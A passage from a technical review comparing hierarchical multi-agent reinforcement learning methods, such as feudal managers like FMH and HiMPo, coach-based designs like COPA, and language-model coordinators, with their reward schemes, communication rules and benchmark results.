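Ahilan and Dayan used the version with 12 landmarks to test which parts of the training procedure matter. Without pretraining, FMH did worse but still beat both flat methods. Without goal repetition, it did no better than MADDPG, but holding each goal for two steps instead of one improved it greatly. Repeating messages barely changed MADDPG's learning curves. The gain therefore depends on both tying the worker's reward to the goal and holding that goal for more than one step.

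MADDPG's weakness also comes partly from its replay buffer, regardless of who sets the rewards. Ahilan and Dayan later showed, in *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020), that old messages in the buffer mislead the listener. A message that meant "red" early in training may mean "blue" later, but the stored record still pairs it with red. They replaced each stored message with the one the speaker would send now. On a version of the task with five landmarks, ordinary MADDPG reliably reached only about four, while corrected MADDPG reached all five more often. The correction also helped with one moving speaker and two listeners, each with its own target.

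The corrected method keeps the shared reward and has no manager, and the 2020 experiments show that it can do better than ordinary MADDPG on this kind of task. Those experiments did not include FMH and used at most four agents, so it is unclear how much of the gap at ten listeners the correction would close.

### Three workers, three targets and three decoys

In Cooperative Communication, each listener has its own target, and the manager only has to pass it on. Ahilan and Dayan designed a second task, Cooperative Coordination, in which the manager has to divide up the work. Three of the six landmarks, chosen at random, are green targets, and the other three are blue decoys. Three workers must cover the green ones, but only the manager sees the colours. All the agents see one another's positions and velocities.

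After 150,000 training episodes, FMH workers covered more than twice as many targets as MADDPG agents by the end of an episode. They rarely collided, while MADDPG and DDPG agents collided over four times as often. FMH penalises only the workers involved in a collision, whereas the flat methods spread the penalty across the team. The lower collision rate may come from this clearer penalty rather than better assignments.

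In one variant, the speaker, which acted as manager, could move and had to cover one of the three targets while directing two workers. It learned to do both, and the team outperformed the two flat methods.

The most direct evidence that the manager learns to assign goals well comes from a test with unequal workers. Ahilan and Dayan made one worker half the normal weight, so it moved faster, and the other two twice the normal weight. They trained the team on random layouts, then tested it with two targets near the workers and one far away. The manager sent the fast worker to the far target in all 10,000 test episodes. Nobody had told the manager which worker was fast, so it had learned this from the results of its earlier choices. An employer could use the same approach to get around adverse selection, the problem of not knowing workers' abilities in advance.

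### Information and choice arrive together

The systems without a manager in these experiments also had no goals, so the results do not show that a manager should choose the goals. FMH also differs from MADDPG and DDPG in using a separate reward for each worker, pretraining and goal repetition. A fair test of who should choose would keep FMH's list of goals, pretraining and goal repetition but let each worker pick its own goals. *Subgoal-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) shows that this is feasible. Like FMH, it trains the low-level policy to a satisfactory standard before the high-level one, but it gives each agent its own high-level policy.

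The manager also has an advantage in these tasks because only it receives the colour information. With 12 landmarks, a worker without a message would pick the right one a twelfth of the time. In Cooperative Coordination, three workers that covered different landmarks without this information would find 1.5 of the three targets on average. The previous section showed that passing on the missing information can remove a controller's advantage. In Cooperative Coordination, a five-bit broadcast would be enough to identify the targets to every worker, since there are 20 ways to pick three green landmarks out of six. The workers can see one another, so a fixed rule could then divide the targets among them. In Cooperative Communication, passing on the information is equivalent to setting a goal, because "your target is red" and "go to red" lead to the same action.

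The designers also made the manager's job easier by writing the list of goals themselves, and each goal was a landmark whose position the workers could already observe. Ahilan and Dayan note that choosing such goals would be hard where useful ones are not obvious, for example when agents learn directly from camera images. They also suggest studying how a manager could reward workers for reporting what they know, since information in FMH flows only downwards.

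### Goals without a fixed list

Later work has gone furthest in replacing the handwritten list of goals, but FeUdal Networks had already replaced it for a single worker. According to *Discovering Temporal Structure*, the manager in FeUdal Networks sets a direction in a learned space instead of a named place. When the worker's movement leads to a better result than expected, training shifts the manager's goal towards the direction the worker moved.

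Marzi, Alippi and Cini (2025), in *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended learned goals to many simultaneous workers in a system called HiMPo. In its simplest form, one manager combines information from every worker and sends each a vector of numbers every few steps. The vector has no preset meaning, so there is no distance to a target from which to compute a reward. HiMPo uses the manager's advantage instead, which measures how much better things went than the manager's value estimate predicted:

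advantage = r + γV(o′) − V(o)

Here r is the reward the worker collected while the goal was in force, V(o) is the manager's estimate of future reward when it sent the goal, and V(o′) is its estimate when the goal expired. Suppose V(o) is 10, the worker collects 3 over five steps, and V(o′) is 9. Ignoring the discount, the advantage is 3 + 9 − 10 = 2, which is divided over the five steps to give the worker 0.4 for each.

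An FMH worker can earn a full reward for achieving a bad goal, whereas a HiMPo worker earns a positive reward only if the result is better than its manager expected, so the task still affects its reward indirectly. Marzi and colleagues proved that maximising HiMPo's worker rewards also maximises the agents' returns from the task, provided that each level trains while the others stay fixed and there is almost no discounting. But in their experiments, all levels trained at once from the start.

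They also tested reward hiding directly, which the FMH experiments did not do. Ten agents gather resources in a grid world. Consuming a resource adds to an agent's own reward, while delivering it to a fixed place makes the episode last longer, which may lead to a higher total reward. The manager was the same in every case, and only the workers' reward changed. The table shows average returns over eight runs.

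| Workers' reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's advantage only | 1,467 | 1,221 | 1,168 |
| Advantage plus the worker's own task reward | 1,682 | 768 | 381 |
| Worker's own task reward only | 565 | 446 | 375 |

On the hard version, workers that directly received any task reward earned about a third as much as those from whom it was hidden. On the easy version, adding the task reward to the advantage did no harm. In another task, where robots explored an area together, the three schemes scored about the same. Hiding the reward seems to matter when a worker's immediate gain conflicts with the longer-term good of the team. The agents in the grid world had individual rewards, so the test does not show how much hiding the reward helps when all agents share one.

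Some designs also give the worker part of the task reward. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air-Ground Delivery in Urban System* (2026) matches delivery orders to drones or ground carriers. For each order, a manager indicates a preferred vehicle type and a worker chooses the specific vehicle. The worker's reward combines the reward shared across the system with a bonus for following the manager's preference or a penalty for ignoring it. A worker can therefore still gain by ignoring the preference if its choice helps the system enough.

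Paolo, Benechehab and colleagues (2025) name FMH as the closest earlier work to their *TAG*, but *TAG* drops both explicit goals and reward hiding. Its upper-level agents send signals that change what the lower-level agents observe, and the lowest level learns from the environment's own reward. On a task in which four agents spread out to cover an area, teams with a single manager learned faster than flat methods but ended up performing about as well. Only versions with an extra layer of managers matched a handwritten rule that assigned each agent a target.

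Some methods for training teams of language-model agents use a stricter workers-first order, in which the workers are frozen while the orchestrator learns. *E$^3$-Orch* (2026) trains an orchestrator to plan and delegate the work, and Puppeteer (2025) trains one to choose which agent acts next. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), freezing limits Puppeteer's gains to what its existing agents can do. FMH's workers keep learning after the manager starts, so they can still improve at the goals it uses most.

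Designers still decide most of the hierarchy. TAG's designers choose the number of levels and the links between them by trial and error. HiMPo can regroup its workers as they move, but only by a rule based on their positions. Marzi and colleagues did not try to learn the hierarchy, because that would take more computation and training data.

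## Coaches: strategy signals with a shared reward

An FMH manager steers its workers by deciding what they are rewarded for, which a coach cannot do. A coach observes the whole situation and sends each player a signal, but every player still learns from the same team reward, so a player benefits from following its signal only when doing so helps the team.

The standard example is COPA, short for coach-and-player, which Liu and colleagues built for teams whose membership changes. A football team that loses a player to a red card may need to defend more, and the best routes for a delivery fleet depend on how many vehicles it has and how much each can carry. Retraining for every line-up would take too much computing, so Liu and colleagues wanted a team that could perform well in line-ups it had not trained in.

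### A vector every T steps

Every T steps, the coach observes the full state, including each player's position and abilities. For each player, the coach's neural network outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution, from which the coach draws a strategy z, a vector of numbers. The player keeps z until the coach sends a new one. At each step, the player's own network uses z, the player's abilities and its history of local observations to estimate the value of each action, and the player takes the action with the highest estimate.

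Like HiMPo's goal vectors, z gets its meaning only in training. Both coach and players use attention, a network component that summarises a list of any length, so the same networks work for three players or six.

A QMIX-style mixing network combines the players' values into one team value. Training reduces the error between that value and the team reward plus the discounted team value at the next step. The coach has no reward or value estimate of its own. Because z is an input to the players' networks, the error can be backpropagated through them to update the coach's network. COPA's coach therefore learns from the error at every step, whereas the goal selectors in the first section learned from the total return over a cycle.

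Because the coach keeps sending strategies after training, Liu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their players, strictly speaking, break the CTDE rule.

### Tying the vector to behaviour

Under this procedure, players can learn to ignore z, because an untrained coach sends vectors that are close to noise and ignoring them may not hurt performance. Liu and colleagues therefore add a training term that favours players whose behaviour reveals which strategy they received.

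The term is based on mutual information, which here measures how much an observer could learn about z by watching what the player sees and does for the rest of the cycle. Computing this directly is impractical, so they train another network, q, to guess z from the state s and the player's later observations and actions, written ζ. They then maximise a lower bound:

I(z; ζ, s) ≥ E[log q(z | ζ, s)] + H(z | s)

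H(z | s) is the entropy of z, which measures how much the coach's vector varies in a given state. The left side minus the right side equals the distance between q's predictions and the best possible predictions, which cannot be negative.

Suppose z is one of two equally likely signals, so its entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. If the player ignores the signal, q can only guess, log q averages −0.69, and the bound is 0. If the player behaves differently under each signal, q can always identify the signal, log q is 0, and the bound is 0.69, or one bit. Maximising the bound encourages players to act on their strategies and the coach to send strategies that change what players do. In the first two experiments below, Liu and colleagues weighted the log q term by 0.001 and the entropy term by 0.0001, so the team reward remained the main objective.

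### Sending a vector only when it has changed

With T = 4, each player receives a message on a quarter of all steps. To send fewer messages, the coach still computes a new vector every T steps but sends it only if it is at least a distance β from the one the player already has. The designer sets β after training, so one trained model can run at many communication rates.

Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can cost. The gap between the best achievable value and the value of a team that follows the rule is at most

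2(nηβ + κ) / (1 − γ)

Here n is the number of players and γ is the discount factor. The constant η limits how sensitive the team's estimated value is to z, so moving one player's vector by a distance d changes the estimate by at most ηd. If every player's vector is out of date by up to β, the estimate is off by at most nηβ. The constant κ is the largest error in the learned values compared with the optimal values for the true state.

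The factor of 2 appears because the estimates can overrate the chosen action and underrate the best one by the same amount, so a team can lose at most twice that amount at one step. Dividing by 1 − γ adds up the losses over all future steps.

The main difficulty is that the theorem assumes the players' value estimates are within κ of the optimal values for someone who sees everything, although the players have only partial observations and a strategy that may be several steps old. Any loss from their limited view therefore goes into κ, whose size the theorem does not limit. Liu and colleagues estimate neither κ nor η. With five players, β = 3 and their discount factor of 0.99, the β part of the bound is 3,000η, so the bound can guarantee a loss below 10 points only if η is below about 0.003. The theorem shows that the loss shrinks as β falls, but it does not predict the scores in the experiments.

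The rule also treats each player separately. If the coach decides to swap two players' targets, one vector may change enough to trigger a message while the other does not, which could send both players to the same target. The bound covers this case only by assuming that small changes in z have small effects.

The threshold reduces the number of messages but not their size. *Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces message size in teams whose members send messages to one another rather than receiving them from a coach. Its training penalises messages that carry more detail than the channel allows. On sparse communication networks, it achieved comparable performance with 67–83% fewer numbers per message. The two methods could probably be combined, though the COPA experiments used fixed-size vectors.

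### Collecting resources with a changing team

In Resource Collection, the main test, players gather red, green and blue resources from a square map and carry them home one at a time. Each player has its own maximum speed and its own efficiency for each colour. Collecting a resource earns the team 10 times the player's efficiency for that colour, and bringing it home earns 1 more. An invader sometimes heads for the home. Catching it earns 4 points, and letting it arrive loses 4. Players see only what is within 0.2 of them on a map 1.8 wide.

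Liu and colleagues trained on teams of two to four players with a few fixed levels of ability. They then tested the same models on teams of five, teams of six, and teams that gained or lost a player every 8 to 12 steps, using 1,000 new scenarios for each. Players' abilities in these tests could take any value in a range, including values not used in training.

The table shows average rewards over five training runs. A-QMIX is an attention-based version of QMIX without a coach, and REFIL is a variant that randomly splits the team in two during training. Liu and colleagues' hand-written greedy rule sends each player to the resource it collects best and sends the player nearest the invader to chase it. The second column shows the share of steps on which players receive global information.

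| Method | Global information | 5 players | 6 players | Changing team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | n/a | 115.3 | 142.4 | 71.6 |
| REFIL | never | 90.5 | 109.3 | 61.5 |
| A-QMIX | never | 96.9 | 115.1 | 66.2 |
| A-QMIX, full view every 4 steps | 25% | 93.1 | 104.2 | 68.9 |
| A-QMIX, constant full view | 100% | 157.4 | 179.6 | 114.3 |
| COPA, β = 0 | 25% | 175.6 | 203.2 | 124.9 |
| COPA, β = 3 | 13% | 168.8 | 195.4 | 120.0 |
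| COPA, β = 5 | 8% | 149.3 | 174.7 | 104.7 |
| COPA, β = 8 | 4% | 109.4 | 130.6 | 80.6 |

Without global information, the learned methods do worse than the greedy rule. COPA beats the greedy rule by about half and also beats players that see the whole map at every step. Cutting messages from 25% to 13% of steps, or from about 36 to 19 per player in a full episode, lowers the five-player score by only 4%. With messages at 4% of steps, about six per player, the score falls below the greedy rule's. The score drops faster as messages are cut in versions of the task where more things change during an episode, such as where resources appear and who is on the team.

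These percentages count only messages from the coach to the players. The coach still observes the full state every four steps, whatever the value of β. In a real fleet, that information would have to reach the coach, and the experiments do not account for this communication.

Liu and colleagues trained teams with T between 2 and 24, and T = 4 did best, ahead of T = 2, so sending strategies more often did not always help. They argue that the coach helps most when it makes players behave consistently over time. FMH likewise did better when its manager held each goal for longer.

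### Information, persistence and capacity

The most informative control is A-QMIX with a full view every four steps. Its players receive global information exactly as often as COPA's, but a team of five scores 93.1, no better than the 96.9 of a team that never receives any. Its results also varied much more between training runs (±20.4 compared with ±2.1). Periodic access to global information therefore does not explain the coach's benefit. A constant full view does help, raising the score to 157.4, about three-quarters of the way from A-QMIX to COPA.

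The difference may be partly because a strategy vector stays among the player's inputs for all four steps, whereas a periodic full view is an input for one step and then remains only in the player's memory. The coach may also make the players' task easier, because a single network computes the strategies of all COPA players together, while a player with a full view still has to work out what its teammates will do. The comparison does not include a version of A-QMIX that keeps each full view in the players' inputs until the next one arrives, which would help separate these explanations.

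COPA also has an extra training term of a kind that none of the A-QMIX baselines have. Without this term, COPA performed about as well as A-QMIX with a constant full view, and with it COPA did better. The coach alone can therefore account for most of the improvement over plain A-QMIX, and the training term for the rest. A similar term might have improved the baselines too.

The coach's effect is confounded with network capacity, because COPA adds a network with its own attention layer and the coach's summary of the state also feeds the mixing network during training. A fair test would keep the coach's network but restrict its input to what the players see, or replace its output with noise. No baseline let each player draw its own z from what it knows, which would directly test whether the coach or the players should choose. The results show that a central signal helps these teams, but not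 whether a central chooser has to produce it.

### Fires and StarCraft battles

The rescue game is harder to explain by a lack of information. Robots of differing skill put out fires on a 10-by-10 grid with a building in each cell. Each fire has a level between 0 and 1, and a robot that acts on a fire lowers its level by the robot's skill. The team's reward is the drop in the sum of the squared levels. A robot with skill 0.5 therefore earns the team 0.8² − 0.3² = 0.55 at a fire of level 0.8, but only 0.25 at a fire of level 0.5, so the team should send robots to the worst fires first.

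Here, A-QMIX and REFIL did worse with a full view than with a partial one. Liu and colleagues suspect that seeing everything complicates learning. Widening the players' sight to the whole grid also lowered performance on the test games. COPA beat all the baselines even when the coach sent messages on only 15% of steps.

*ALMA* (Iqbal, Costales and Sha, 2022) describes COPA as mainly a remedy for partial observability. The rescue game suggests that COPA does more, because players who could see everything did worse than players with a narrow view and a coach. ALMA's design fits this explanation, since its central controller assigns each agent to one subtask, such as a burning building, and the agent's policy ignores the rest of the environment. Unlike coaching methods, ALMA trains agents on a separate reward for each subtask. Iqbal and colleagues report that it outperformed the hierarchical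 and flat methods they tested, including COPA.

The last COPA experiment used StarCraft battles with three to eight units on each side. Liu and colleagues made an existing version harder by scattering the players' units in two to four groups and shortening the units' sight range. They also added REFIL's random splitting to COPA's training, because it helped on these maps. The table shows win rates from three trained models per method. The units on 3-8sz are Zealots and Stalkers, and those on 3-8MMM are Marines, Marauders and Medics.

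| Method | 3-8sz | 3-8MMM |
|---|---|---|
| REFIL | 12.9% | 5.8% |
| REFIL, full view every 4 steps | 22.1% | 8.5% |
| COPA, β = 0 | 26.1% | 11.6% |
| COPA, β = 3 | 14.3% | 9.0% |

COPA doubled REFIL's win rate on both maps, though even the best team lost about three games in four. Giving REFIL a periodic full view closed 70% of the gap on 3-8sz and almost half of it on 3-8MMM. The remaining four-point difference on 3-8sz is smaller than the reported uncertainty for REFIL with periodic views (±8 points). So periodic access to the same information can help, although it gave no benefit in Resource Collection.

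### Changing teams without a run-time coach

Later work has tried to keep the benefits of a coach without needing one at run time. In *HCPO*, Liu, Tu and colleagues (2025), a different group from COPA's, criticise COPA for relying on run-time communication and on QMIX's mixing rule. In their system, a central "conductor" selects one of K instructions for the whole team, and each agent chooses its action based on that instruction and what it observes.

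A shared instruction lets agents coordinate their exploration. For example, a single coin flip can choose between "A north, B south" and "A south, B north", so two robots can try both plans without the collisions that would occur if each robot flipped its own coin.

The central conductor is used only during training. Each agent also has a local conductor, which learns to make the same choice as the central one from the agent's own observations. At run time the agents use only their local conductors and exchange no messages. HCPO beat strong baselines on StarCraft, simulated robot control and simple particle tasks. The design's main weakness is that agents with different observations may choose different instructions and carry out parts of incompatible plans.

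Another approach is to build the players' abilities into their policies. *Capability-Aware Shared Hypernetworks for Flexible Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025) introduces CASH, which adapts a shared policy to the robots' capabilities using a hypernetwork, a network that produces weights for another network. The same observation can therefore lead a fast robot and a slow one to act differently. In simulated firefighting and mining, CASH succeeded far more often with unseen teams than a shared policy that received the capabilities as extra inputs. COPA's baselines also received abilities as ordinary inputs, so a stronger way of using that information might have narrowed the gap to the coach.

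Agents may cope with some changes in their team without special methods. LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, tested agents that learn independently with PPO, a widely used policy-training algorithm, in teams of observers and drones. These agents worked with unfamiliar teammates about as well as agents trained with a rotating set of partners. The unfamiliar teammates had learned with different algorithms, but the experiment did not vary the number of teammates or their abilities, which are the changes COPA addresses.

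### Language models as coaches

A pretrained language model can choose strategies for a team without learning to do so from the team's reward. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*, a study from the game company Electronic Arts, Hösch, Sestini and colleagues (2026) used Gemma 3 27B to choose strategies for two agents in a two-against-two game. The first team to hold a target zone for a total of eight seconds wins.

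About twice a second, the model reads a text summary of the global state, such as "health: LOW", and assigns each agent one of four skills: navigate to the zone, fight, secure the zone or retreat to a health pickup. Each agent carries out its skill using local observations, making about six low-level decisions between assignments. Unlike COPA's vectors, these goals have names, and the designers wrote a separate reward to train each skill. The team reward therefore trains neither level, and the model is a coach only in that it has a global view and sends signals to the agents.

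Hösch and colleagues compared the system with a flat method and with a behaviour tree, a set of hand-written rules with access to the same global information. Each pair of methods played 1,000 games.

| Match | Wins for the first | Wins for the second | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model vs flat method | 67.0% | 19.2% | 13.8% |
| Behaviour tree vs flat method | 72.2% | 16.8% | 11.0% |
| Behaviour tree vs language model | 51.5% | 46.4% | 2.1% |

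The flat agents were the best fighters, with about two kills for each death, but lost most games because they did not control the zone. They saw only local observations and had no separately trained skills, so it is unclear which part of the language-model system gave it the advantage.

The behaviour tree is a better comparison for the choice of strategy. Its lead of 5.1 points over the language model has a margin of error of about six points, so it could be 11 points better or one point worse. Hösch and colleagues call the two results statistically equivalent (p = 0.103), but 1,000 games were not enough to settle the question. The language model did better against people, winning 25.6% of 90 games to the tree's 13.3%, and nine of the 15 participants found its agents the most human-like. Hösch and colleagues suggest that the language model did not beat the tree because it sometimes switched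 skills too early and had no information about how well a skill was working. They tested only one game and one language model.

*SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies when a language model should send new instructions. Its coordinator sees the full state and writes a sequence of actions for each agent in one call, including explicit waits such as "hold until your teammate arrives". If agents end up waiting for each other in a circle, the system asks for a new plan. A small separate network checks whether changes in the environment have made the plan out of date, and calls the language model again only if they have. COPA's β rule makes a similar decision, but the coach must compute a new strategy before deciding whether to send it. SyncPlan's detector avoids that computationally demanding step.

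In the commercial game Honor of Kings, SyncPlan's coordinator directed up to five heroes to eliminate a chosen opponent and succeeded 86.3% of the time. DPT-Agent, the best earlier language-model system, succeeded 68.7% of the time with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 71.4% with DeepSeek-R1. Much of SyncPlan's lead comes from fine-tuning, which DPT-Agent did not have. With the same off-the-shelf models, SyncPlan scored 72.1% and 74.4%, about three points higher in each case and within the margin of error. It was also two to three times faster.

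The choice of when to replan had a larger effect. The table compares versions of the fine-tuned coordinator. The Overcooked task is a two-agent cooking game with unexpected events, such as an agent dropping what it is holding.

| When the coordinator makes a new plan | Honor of Kings | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|
| No check for outdated plans | 71.4% | 82.3% |
| At fixed intervals (two settings) | 73.0% and 77.1% | 23.5% in both |
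| When the detector finds the plan outdated | 86.3% | 94.1% |

In Overcooked, replanning at fixed intervals was far worse than never checking the plan, because new plans kept interrupting half-finished ones. In COPA, sending strategies every two steps was worse than every four, which may reflect a milder form of the same problem. SyncPlan did worse than learned control on one Overcooked layout with unexpected events, where it succeeded 88.3% of the time and an RL method trained for the game succeeded 96.2%. SyncPlan was not compared with task-specific RL in Honor of Kings.

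Language models can also reduce the training that the lower level needs. In L2M2, a language model plans without any training on the task, and agents that learn by multi-agent reinforcement learning carry out its subgoals. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), a survey, reports that L2M2 performs comparably to methods without a language model while using less than 20% of their training samples. Geng et al. (2025) found that L2M2 remained effective without predefined subgoals in a StarCraft-like task where the baselines consistently failed.

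Other systems use the word "coach" for a language model that acts only during training. In *CRAFT* (2025), language models break a task for several robots into subtasks, write a reward function for each and revise that function if the robots fail. The models choose no goals once the robots are working. In *LLM-Mediated Guidance of MARL Systems*, Siedler and Gemp (2025) let a language model temporarily take over steering the agents while they learn. Their three simulated aircraft fight a wildfire, and the model can issue new tasks every 300 steps.

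Without intervention, the aircraft earned an average of 238 per episode. With one language model passing on the instructions, they earned 372 when another model wrote a free-form strategy and 438 when the instructions told each aircraft to go to its closest fire. Rewards were also higher under the closest-fire rule with a second language model passing on the instructions (376 versus 331), although the paper's abstract describes the free-form strategies as having the stronger effect. These rewards come from training runs in which the interventions were active, so they do not measure how well the aircraft would fight fires on their own afterwards.

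## Feudal managers and coaches compared

Feudal managers and coaches work in much the same way at run time. They differ mainly in what a worker gains by following their messages, and this difference matters most when a message is wrong.

| | Feudal manager (FMH) | Coach (COPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's reward | Progress towards the named goal, plus its own costs such as collisions | The team's reward |
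| Message | One item from a list, with a preset meaning | A vector of numbers that acquires its meaning in training |
| Information for training | Each agent's own observations, actions and reward | The full state, every player's values, and errors that pass from the players' networks into the coach's |
| Cost of a wrong instruction | Falls on the manager | Falls on every player |

The two designs differ by definition only in the reward row of the table. Ahilan and Dayan trained each agent on local information, but they note that FMH could also use centralised training. A coach could send items from a fixed list, as the conductor in HCPO does.

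The other rows still matter to a designer, because FMH needs a handwritten list of goals and rewards, and COPA needs access to the full state during training.

The last row matters more as the team grows. Suppose ten agents share an averaged score, and a wrong instruction lowers one agent's score by 2 points. The average falls by 0.2. Under a coach, all ten players receive that loss, including the nine with correct instructions, whereas no worker under a feudal manager does.

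### One wrong instruction

A worker stands at 0 on a line. The correct target is at −1, but the controller names a target at +1. The team's reward is minus the worker's final distance from the correct target.

| Where the worker ends up | Team's reward | Feudal worker's reward | Coached player's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (obeys) | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 (stays put) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 (correct target) | 0 | −2 | 0 |

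The feudal worker gets its best possible reward, 0, by obeying, while the team scores −2. Even if it could see the correct target, going there would lower its reward by 2 points. The coached player gets the team's −2 for obeying, and after enough such experiences, it may learn to ignore the coach.

Ignoring the controller is sensible in this one case, but it can stop the controller from ever improving. Let p be the probability that the controller names the correct target, and q the probability that the worker obeys instead of staying put. The average rewards are:

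team: −1 + q(2p − 1)

feudal worker: −1 + q

The feudal worker's reward rises with q for any p, so the worker learns to obey even a manager that guesses. Once the worker always obeys, the team's reward is 2p − 2, which depends only on the manager's accuracy. The manager then loses exactly 2 points for each wrong name, which gives it a clear signal to learn from.

Under a coach, both the coach and the player learn from the team's reward. Obeying more often helps only if the coach's probability p of naming the right target is above ½, and naming the right target more often helps only if the player sometimes obeys. If the coach guesses at random and the player ignores the guesses, neither can gain by changing alone. Using squared distance in the reward makes this worse, because following a guess then averages −2 while staying put still scores −1. The original version of the Cooperative Communication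 task used squared distance, and Ahilan and Dayan found that it worked slightly worse for every algorithm they tried.

One way out is to reward the player for behaviour that depends on the message. Yang, Borovikov and Zha (2019), in *Hierarchical Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Skill Discovery*, did this for agents that choose their own skills. A separate network, the decoder, tries to guess the chosen skill from the agent's movements, and the agent's low-level reward is

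α × team reward + (1 − α) × probability the decoder gives to the chosen skill

They start with α at 1 and lower it towards 0.6 as the team starts to win. In the example with a guessing coach, when α = 0.6, a player that acts on the message averages 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 1 = −0.2. A player that ignores it averages 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.4, since the decoder can only guess between two messages. Acting on the message now gives a higher average reward, so the coach has something to learn from.

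COPA's information term has a similar purpose, but in Liu and colleagues' loss function it adjusts the coach's messages, not the players' rewards. COPA also worked fairly well without the term, so a coach and its players do not always get stuck.

A weakness of feudal obedience is that the team can do no better than the manager's goals allow. If the manager's list contained only +1 and 0, the best possible team reward would be −1, however well the manager learned. The FMH experiments did not test a missing goal or a worker that could spot a mistake, because all the targets were on the list and the workers could not see which were correct.

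HiMPo is a feudal system, but its workers' incentives in this example are more like a coached player's, because the workers learn from the manager's advantage. If the manager expected −1, a worker that follows the wrong instruction receives −2 − (−1) = −1, and one that follows the right instruction receives +1. A feudal worker therefore avoids a penalty for following a bad instruction only if its reward measures progress towards the goal itself.

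### HAMMER: messages without goals

*HAMMER* (Gupta, Srinivasaraghavan and colleagues, 2021) tested a third design, in which a central agent sends messages but sets no goals. It receives all the agents' observations and sends each agent one number at every step. All the agents, including the central one, learn from the environment's reward, and the others can ignore the number they receive. The central agent is closer to a coach than to a feudal manager, but each message lasts only one step and no term ties the agents' behaviour to it.

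The main test was Cooperative Navigation, in which three agents try to cover three landmarks within 25 steps. The shared reward is minus the distance from each landmark to its nearest agent, minus 1 for each collision. The agents' observations contain 54 numbers in total. Gupta and colleagues trained the central agent in three ways, with five runs of 500,000 episodes each.

| Version | How the central agent learns | Result |
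|---|---|---|
| HAMMERv1 | By trial and error from the agents' reward | Slightly better than independent agents without messages |
| HAMMERv2 | From training errors that pass back through the message from the agents' network | Much better than v1, but progress slowed after about 250,000 episodes |
| HAMMERv3 | As in v2, with added noise that pushes each message towards one of two extremes | Best of the three |

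The weak result for v1 is consistent with the arithmetic above. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the central agent sometimes sent a useful message that the receiver could not yet interpret, so the poor reward counted against the message. The shared reward also penalised good messages to some agents when messages to others were bad. In v2, the central agent learns directly how a different message would have changed the receiver's choice. COPA trains its coach in the same way, which may help explain why it can learn without the information term.

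Agents that received random numbers instead of messages did slightly worse than agents that received no messages, so the benefit came from the messages' content. Giving every agent all 54 numbers made performance much worse. The agents may therefore benefit more from a short summary than from the full information, as in COPA's rescue game.

When the agents could not see one another, HAMMERv2 beat HAMMERv3. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the agents then needed more detail than HAMMERv3's nearly binary messages could carry. In a harder task, where two-legged robots carry a package together and each has its own reward, HAMMERv3 did considerably better than independent learners. Adding the central agent increased training time from 12 to 14 hours in Cooperative Navigation and from 14 to 18 hours in the walking task.

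The results are learning curves without a table of final scores, and none of the comparisons includes a manager that sets goals. Gupta and colleagues point out that feudal networks partly pretrain their workers, and say that HAMMER does better when both levels learn together. The experiments they describe do not test this claim, because they include no pretrained version.

### Head-to-head results

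No published experiment appears to compare FMH with COPA directly, and the scores in the two original papers are not comparable. FMH's score is the negative of a distance, measured for a fixed team in a 25-step episode. COPA's score is the number of points earned by collecting resources, measured for teams of varying size in episodes of up to 145 steps.

Ahilan and Dayan's baselines were MADDPG and DDPG, whose agents could send messages, while Liu and colleagues' were A-QMIX and REFIL, whose agents could not. An FMH listener observes the position of every landmark and lacks only the colour of its target, whereas a COPA player sees only a small part of the map. A larger lead over the baselines in one paper could therefore come from the task, the baselines or the information the agents lack.

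The closest available comparison is between COPA and ALMA, which stands in for FMH. ALMA's agents learn from the reward of the subtask they are given, so the controller's choice of subtask determines each agent's reward, as in a feudal system. Iqbal and colleagues matched COPA's communication frequency to ALMA's and told COPA which subtask each object belonged to.

In SaveTheCity, a game where agents with different abilities put out fires and rebuild a city, COPA did not learn a reasonable policy in the time allowed. In StarCraft battles against several enemy armies, ALMA beat COPA in three of four settings. Its lead was largest with Stalkers and Zealots when its team was one unit short. The next-best methods won about 20% of battles in that setting. With equal teams of Marines, Marauders and Medivacs, COPA was competitive with ALMA, and the best win rates were about 75%.

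ALMA narrows each agent's view to its subtask, and it did significantly worse without this restriction. COPA received subtask labels, but its players' views were not restricted this way, so ALMA's lead does not show that subtask rewards are better than a shared reward.

*CORD* (Matsuyama, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports a different ranking when it uses COPA and ALMA as baselines. Its central controller assigns roles to agents, which learn from the team's reward plus two bonuses. One encourages roles that depend on what teammates are doing, and the other encourages different agents to take different roles.

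The Resource Collection scores in the table are for teams in which the learned policy controlled only some agents and had to work with unfamiliar built-in ones. The StarCraft results are win rates for teams of a size not used in training. The unit codes come from the COPA experiments.

| Test | COPA | ALMA | CORD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource Collection, 5 agents | 130.0 | 54.9 | 139.2 |
| Resource Collection, 6 agents | 149.9 | 65.9 | 166.3 |
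| StarCraft, 2sz | 66.0% | 37.1% | 69.6% |
| StarCraft, 8sz | 37.0% | 37.5% | 49.1% |
| StarCraft, 2MMM | 25.2% | 16.4% | 28.8% |
| StarCraft, 8MMM | 61.2% | 61.7% | 71.3% |

COPA scored more than twice as high as ALMA in Resource Collection, and ALMA's scores varied far more between runs (±31 compared with ±2 for five agents). In StarCraft, COPA outperformed ALMA with two units and matched it with eight. Matsuyama and colleagues attribute ALMA's weaker results to its reliance on a preset number of subtasks. This design may suit Resource Collection poorly, because an agent that gathers resources, carries them home and chases invaders does not stay within one part of the task. Matsuyama and colleagues also argue that COPA handles global information crudely and does badly with mixed types of unit, but COPA was second only to CORD on 2sz.

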